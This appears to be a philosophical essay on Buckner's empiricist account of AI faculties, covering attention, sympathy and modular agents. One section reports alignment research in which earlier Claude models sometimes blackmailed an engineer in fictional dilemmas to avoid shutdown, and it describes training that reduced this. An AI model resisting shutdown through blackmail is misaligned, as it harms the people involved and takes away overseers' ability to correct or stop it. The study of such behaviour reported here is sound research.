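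Commercial language models are poorly suited to testing whether networks can handle new kinds of sentences, because their training text contains almost every kind. Researchers instead train networks on artificial datasets that leave out certain combinations. Standard transformers are nearly perfect at using a known word in a familiar structure. They fail almost completely at some new structures, such as when a phrase like "on the table" describes only the object of a sentence in training but describes the subject in the test. Later work attributed much of this failure to quirks in the datasets, and transformers did significantly better once researchers removed those quirks.

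In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and it learned to infer the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than were in its training data. Millière and Buckner think the disagreement depends on whether the network is supposed to match an ideal symbol system, which would never make such errors, or people, who are not perfectly systematic either.

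They also discuss evidence from inside the networks. On some tasks, language models link an object to its properties by adding the same "binding ID", a kind of numerical tag, to the representations of both. If "red" and "cube" share one tag and "blue" and "sphere" share another, the model can keep track of which color belongs to which object, which CLIP seemed unable to do.

Whether such a network counts as a classical symbol system is still disputed. An empiricist could accept either answer. If training alone produces something like symbols and rules, Fodor was right that thought needs them, but it doesn't follow that they have to be innate.

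### James on preparing to perceive

To bind the right color to the right object, a system must pick out the relevant words, which requires attention. Buckner discusses language in his chapter on attention partly because understanding grammar may require something that points to the right place in a sentence.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described attention as "the taking possession by the mind, in clear and vivid form", of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. He explained it through two processes. One is the adjustment of the sense organs, as when the eyes focus. The other is "ideational preparation", which means forming an idea of something expected before it arrives. For example, people can hear a faint overtone in a musical note more easily after hearing that tone alone and keeping it in mind. This preparation can also mislead, as when someone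 waiting for a distant clock to strike keeps thinking they hear it.

On this account, attention depends heavily on imagination, because the mind prepares by forming an idea of something that isn't there yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes James among the deflationary theorists, who explain attention through other processes instead of treating it as a special power. James is therefore a slightly odd philosopher to cite in support of a separate attention module, although Buckner allows that faculties may overlap.

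### Self-attention with three words

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, earlier language networks had to compress everything relevant from the past into a single memory state, a bottleneck that self-attention removes.

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers from the word's current representation: a query, a key and a value. It does this with matrices that it learned in training. Stacking the lists for all the words gives the tables *Q*, *K* and *V* in the formula:

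Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The network multiplies one word's query by another word's key, number by number, and adds the results to score how relevant the second word is to the first. It divides each score by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to mix the values.

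In the words "river bank flooded", "bank" could refer to a riverside or a business. In this example, its query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the two numbers in each value stand for water and money.

| Word | Key | Score | Score / √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |
| flooded | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (8, 0) |

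The weighted mixture is about (8.6, 1.2). The value for "bank" was evenly divided between water and money, but the mixture leans heavily toward water. The network also computes mixtures for "river" and "flooded" in parallel, and it uses the results to update each word's representation.

Real networks use much longer lists, whose individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning. They also run many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. One head may track which verb goes with which subject, and another may track what "it" refers to. In models that generate text, each word can draw only on itself and the words before it, so "bank" would get nothing from "flooded".

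### Does self-attention deserve its name?

The best reason to compare self-attention with James's theory is that both involve prediction. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so training gives weight to whatever improves those predictions. After processing "the clock struck", a model assigns high probabilities to words like "twelve", which resembles James's listener waiting for the chime.

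The resemblance is incomplete because expecting the chime changes how James's listener hears it. In a standard transformer, the earlier words affect how the network interprets the next word, but the predicted probabilities do not. In his talk *Ideational Preparation Is All You Need*, Buckner (2022) likewise argues that deep learning has not yet fully implemented this part of James's theory. He thinks this part fits better with predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong.

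This advice is more specific than what Rushing and Herrmann found in many of the book's chapters. Some engineers are working on related ideas. In *Beyond Attention*, Adeel (2025) proposes a transformer in which queries, keys and values adjust one another to select relevant information before attention operates. Adeel took the idea from research on brain cells, not from James.

Much of twentieth-century psychology treated attention as a response to limited capacity, since people can't process everything at once and have to leave most of it out. This is a reason to reject the name "attention" for self-attention, which compares every word with every word. A thousand words require a million comparisons. Softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so even "flooded" contributes a little to "bank". The weights for each word compete because they have to add up to 1, but "river" and "bank"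 have separate sets of weights and don't compete with each other for a shared supply. Some newer models, including ones from DeepSeek, first select a limited number of earlier words and apply full attention only to those. They do this to save computation, which is much closer to the psychologists' reason for attention.

Self-attention also lacks the connection to action that many philosophers consider essential to attention. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes attention as selecting a target, or being captured by one, in a way that leads the subject to respond to it. James went further and wrote that "Volition is nothing but attention" (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Attention and consciousness*, 2022). A single attention head has no goals and does not respond to a target. It passes a mixture of numbers to the next part of the network. A user's question can change which words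 get weight, but the purpose comes from the user.

James thought that interest decides much of what people notice. This is a difficulty for empiricists, because a newborn then has to start with some interests of its own, whereas engineers choose the training objective that determines what counts as relevant for a transformer. A general preference for anything new or surprising would satisfy Buckner's rule against innate knowledge of particular subjects. An innate interest in faces, which the experiment on human fetuses seems to suggest, would probably break it.

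## Social cognition and the coordination of the faculties

What a newborn cares about matters even more for social cognition, the last of Buckner's five faculties. Buckner has few working systems to interpret here, and he calls existing attempts "nascent" and his own suggestions speculative. He wants to add the missing capacity for empathy, along with the moral learning that he thinks grows out of it.

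### Outwitting others or feeling with them

According to the well-known Machiavellian theory, social life is a contest, and primates evolved large brains because predicting and manipulating rivals gave them an advantage. For example, a chimpanzee that knows a dominant male hasn't seen a hidden banana can wait until he leaves before taking it. To do this, a machine would need a theory of mind, a way of working out what others believe and want, and so what they will do next.

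People can use such inferences to cooperate as well as to compete. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, describe how people use commonsense psychology to learn from one another and to teach. A teacher, for example, can work out what a pupil has misunderstood in order to help. But a swindler could use the same inference, because someone can predict another person's feelings accurately without caring about that person.

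Buckner fears that research on artificial social cognition has taken on too many rationalist assumptions and may be heading down "blind alleys". He also thinks researchers judge machines and animals by too flattering a view of people, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". For example, psychologists who doubt that animals have a theory of mind often assume that humans reason about one another in sophisticated ways, when people may often rely on simple cues. Buckner starts instead from the sentimentalists, who held that morality begins in feeling.

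### De Grouchy on the infant and its nurse

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people sympathize by imagining themselves in someone else's situation. Sophie de Grouchy translated the book into French and published it in 1798 with her own letters on sympathy. According to Bergès, in *Empathy in Sophie de Grouchy (1764–1822)*, de Grouchy thought Smith had noted the effects of sympathy without tracing it to its "first cause". She looked for that cause in the body, particularly in a baby's physical relationship with its nurse.

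In the 2016 English edition of de Grouchy's *Letters on Sympathy*, "sympathy" covers shared pleasures as well as shared pains. A baby depends on its nurse for food, so the nurse's pain can affect the baby if it interrupts a feeding. This earliest sympathy requires no theory of what the nurse is thinking. As memory, reason and imagination develop, the child begins to feel for people it doesn't depend on, and to recognize grief as well as bodily pain. Moral ideas come later, when reflection makes these feelings more general. De Grouchy thought this required an education that develops abstract thinking and exposes children to other people's suffering.

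De Grouchy also knew that sympathy can be partial. According to *Sophie de Grouchy's Letters on Sympathy*, she thought that bonds of love, friendship or party can encourage self-conceit and faction. Remorse counters this by strengthening the sense that people are naturally equal, on which she based moral norms. A machine that learned sympathy from one caregiver would presumably need a similar correction.

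A simple learning rule shows how the earliest step could happen without any innate concern for others. Let *V* be the value that a simulated infant assigns to the sound of its caregiver crying, starting at 0, and let *r* be the reward that follows the sound:

*V* ← *V* + 0.5(*r* − *V*)

If the caregiver's distress interrupts a feeding, with a penalty of 10 points, *V* falls to −5. After two more interruptions it is −8.75. The infant now treats crying as bad, although nobody programmed it to care about anyone. But it would be equally content if something muffled the sound, because it has only learned to dislike crying. De Grouchy relies on imagination, reflection and education to explain how it comes to care about the person who cries, and an engineer would find those steps much harder to specify.

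Buckner suggests that real infants can share a caregiver's emotional state more directly, without having to infer it, because newborns don't yet have a clear sense of where their own body ends and the caregiver's begins. A crying baby also changes how its caregiver feels. This blurred boundary might explain shared distress without an innate module for understanding other people. But the baby would still have to pick up the caregiver's state from a face, a voice or a touch, and a nativist could argue that doing so requires a specialized innate mechanism.

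### An upbringing for machines

Buckner concludes that engineers have to backtrack, first building better models of human emotional reactions and then designing a course of learning that refines those reactions as social life does in infancy and childhood. He sees early steps in this direction in affective computing, which develops systems that recognize or simulate emotions, and in artificial rearing studies, which control what a developing learner experiences.

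In his interview with Brain Inspired, Buckner calls emotion the weak point of recent deep learning and connects it with the difficulty of defining success outside games. A program that learns from rewards needs some measure of how well it is doing, such as the score in an Atari game, but ordinary life doesn't provide one. People handle this badly too, as when they pursue citation counts or social media likes that make them miserable.

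Buckner thinks that listening to the body is one way people coordinate their faculties. He mentions that Lucy Cheke, who studies animal cognition at Cambridge, has suggested that deep learning mostly models wanting. Animals also have systems for liking and needing, and the three compete. For example, a hungry animal may want to keep exploring when it needs to eat. Buckner thinks that building anything comparable may take a technological leap.

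Rushing and Herrmann consider the proposal perhaps the book's most novel suggestion for machine learning, but they think it needs "further fleshing out" before it can guide anyone. They are right that the outline leaves the hardest decisions open. A usable design would have to specify which emotional reactions come first, how the agent's needs affect its training, and what it must be able to do before moving to the next stage. Veselý (2025), in *Cameron J. Buckner*, finds that the evidence for similarities between people and networks is strongest in the chapter on perception and declines with each later chapter, ending with the one on social cognition.

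### Teaching conduct through reasons

AI companies now shape their models' conduct in a very different way. Buckner does not make this comparison, and his book appeared three years before the research described here. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a fault in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In fictional dilemmas, earlier versions had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

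The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in similar dilemmas. This reduced the model's rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included more of the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In the most efficient training set, the user faced the dilemma instead, and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice (tokens are words or pieces of words) worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test.

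Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that act well. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Some stories described a character's inner monologue and how it dealt with self-criticism or difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories lowered misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

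This resembles the end of de Grouchy's sequence, where education and reflection produce principles, but it lacks the beginning, because the model learns from descriptions of emotion and has never depended on a caregiver. Its improvement counts somewhat against Buckner's warning about blind alleys, since training that emphasized reasons changed its conduct in situations unlike the training examples. An empiricist could reply that the model benefits indirectly from the childhoods of the people who wrote its training text. Either way, a model without any empathy could pass, because the dilemmas tested whether it would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

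### Sympathy without needs

Expressing empathy requires much less than having it. *In praise of empathic AI* describes evidence that people can benefit from expressions of empathy even when they believe the empathy is simulated. Some users of the chatbot Replika feel deep affection for it, which they could do even if nothing in the chatbot corresponded to concern.

On de Grouchy's account, sympathy begins with the infant's own pain, so a system with nothing at stake would have no feeling to extend to others. Suppose engineers give a robot a "distress" variable that rises when someone nearby cries. If the variable affects only the robot's tone of voice, the robot merely expresses empathy. If it makes the robot help the person even when that means giving up something the robot needs, the variable does part of what sympathy does in people.

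For this, the robot would need something it could lose, but it might not need a biological body, because even a simulated agent can have an energy supply to maintain. Whether it would also feel anything is a separate question, which Buckner can leave open because he claims only to model how the faculties work.

### The Control Problem

An agent with needs and sympathies would often have to choose between them, which makes the Control Problem, that of coordinating several faculties, harder. In 2023, Buckner observed that researchers had usually added only one or two faculties at a time. Evolution had millions of years to balance the faculties, and he expects a long period of exploration in AI as well.

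Memory might favor one action while imagination predicts that another will turn out better. An agent also has to distinguish what it remembers from what it has imagined. If an episodic controller stored an imagined success as a real one, it could keep repeating a move that had never worked, because its stored values never decrease. Hume worried about such confusions and thought that memories differ from fancies in having greater force and vivacity. Buckner recommends passages like Hume's to engineers as inspiration, without claiming that they contain an algorithm.

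One possible solution is to use reinforcement learning to train another network to select which module to follow. DeepMind's Imagination-Augmented Agents did something similar on a small scale by learning how much to rely on their simulations. In his interview with Brain Inspired, Buckner was unsure whether this would be enough to choose among memories, mental images and an internal monologue, and in 2022 he had not yet seen a model designed to do so.

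Buckner assigns much of the coordination to attention. As Veselý explains, attention would direct the agent's other processes and distribute resources among the modules. This fits the view of James, who equated volition with attention, but a single layer of self-attention cannot do all of this.

### Talking to oneself

Buckner discusses inner speech, or silently talking to oneself, alongside attention and control. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky traced inner speech to conversation. As *MIRROR* (2025) summarizes his theory, children internalize social dialogue and use it to regulate themselves. If he is right, social cognition helps solve the Control Problem as well as adding to it, because children learn from other people how to direct their own minds.

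*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) turns Vygotsky's idea into two functions:

*z* = *f*(*s*)

*a* = *g*(*s*, *z*)

Here *s* is what the agent observes, *z* is its inner speech and *a* is its action. An agent cooking with a partner might see the partner carry onions to the pot, say to itself "I'll get the plates", and act on both the observation and the remark. A few words can stand for a plan with several steps. The process is partly random, so the same scene can lead to different remarks and actions.

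*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) notes that inner speech helps people keep a goal in mind and monitor their reasoning, but that relying on it alone leads to overload when the reasoning becomes too complex. A language model that writes out its reasoning has some advantage because it can draw on its earlier steps, as long as they fit in its context window.

Other designs divide the work among components. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024) describes an agent with a Talker, which converses with the user, and a slower Reasoner, which forms beliefs and stores them in a shared memory. The Talker uses the latest stored belief and may answer before the Reasoner has updated it, which is a small-scale example of the Control Problem. *MIRROR* combines a Talker with an "Inner Monologue Manager" and a "Cognitive Controller", and has all of them refer to the system as "I", based on the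 prediction that this will make the system more coherent.

### Several modules or one network?

Such agents look like good evidence for the DoGMA. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Buckner describe language agents as systems in which a language model directs specialized modules and is only one component of the full agent. By 2026, leading AI systems commonly combined a model with memory stores, tools and written reasoning.

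But Buckner wanted his modules to be neural networks, and most of these parts aren't. An agent's memory store is often a database or a set of text files, and its tools are ordinary programs. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini discuss agents built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues that record their observations and plans in a stream of text. Memory and planning are distinct functions in these agents, but a single language model does more or less all the cognitive work, and the program around the model separates these functions. In this respect the agents are closer to older hybrids such as ACT-R and Soar than to the DoGMA.

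Buckner's view of attention is better supported. Retrieved memories, tool outputs and the model's own reasoning usually enter the same sequence of text, where self-attention determines how much each one affects the next word. Attention therefore helps coordinate the agent's parts, though within a single network.

The rival interpretation is that scale has made separate faculty modules unnecessary, as "The Bitter Lesson" would suggest. A single large transformer can describe a picture, recall a fact, invent a story and plan a journey. In a more careful account, *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that one learning mechanism underlies most of deep learning. A network produces an output, and the training procedure compares it with a target and makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error.

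The main difference between tasks is where the target comes from. The target is the next word for a language model and the added noise for a diffusion model. Chess is harder because the result arrives only at the end of the game, so a program uses its own later estimates as targets. If it estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent and, a move later, at 70 percent, training moves the first estimate toward 70.

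This uniformity fits Sutton's view better than Buckner's, which emphasizes the differences between faculties. But Rothschild also insists that the mechanism succeeds only within particular architectures, which earlier theorists of learning by association never imagined. He goes too far in saying that only convolutional structure makes it feasible to train networks to recognize images, since vision transformers work without it. His broader point still holds, because vision transformers have a structure of their own. The evidence so far favors building in some general structure, but it doesn't show that engineers should divide that structure by faculty.

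Rothschild is more cautious than Buckner about empiricism. AI's success in vision, language and games shows that one mechanism can learn in many domains, but not that human learners lack innate biases for particular domains. He thinks the developmental evidence for such biases about number, agents and space still stands. He does credit AI with undermining an argument, made by nativists from Plato to Fodor, that nativism must be true because no workable account of learning exists.

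He also cites a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and her colleagues that specialized adaptations evolved mainly in perception, attention, motivation and movement, while the central processes of learning remained general. This would be awkward for Buckner, because it implies innate specialization in two of his five faculties and in the motives that de Grouchy's infant starts with.

### Faculties as a list of tests

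Faculties can also organize research without being parts of a machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for comparing AI systems with people. The framework lists ten faculties, including four of Buckner's five.

| Buckner's faculty | Place in DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|
| Perception | A basic faculty |
| Memory | A basic faculty, separate from learning |
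| Imagination | Not among the ten; mental images come under generation |
| Attention | A basic faculty |
| Social cognition | A composite faculty, which draws on several others |

The other six are generation, learning, reasoning, problem solving, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is a system's ability to monitor and control its own thinking. Coordination therefore falls largely under executive functions and metacognition, whereas Buckner would assign more of it to attention.

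Burnell and colleagues describe what a system can do without taking a position on how. They recommend testing each system as a whole, with its built-in tools, because the core model is becoming harder to separate from the rest. A single undivided transformer could in principle do well on all ten faculties, so the framework provides no support for separate modules.

It also has no obvious place for sympathy. It defines social cognition as interpreting social information and responding appropriately. What a system tends to do, including how far it shares human values, counts as a "propensity" and falls outside the ten faculties, so a skilled manipulator might score well. The researchers also report large gaps in existing tests of social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition.

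Researchers could test whether faculties need separate modules by training a modular agent and a single network with the same data and computing power, then removing the agent's modules one at a time. Outsiders would have trouble doing this with the leading systems, because companies often don't disclose how these systems work.
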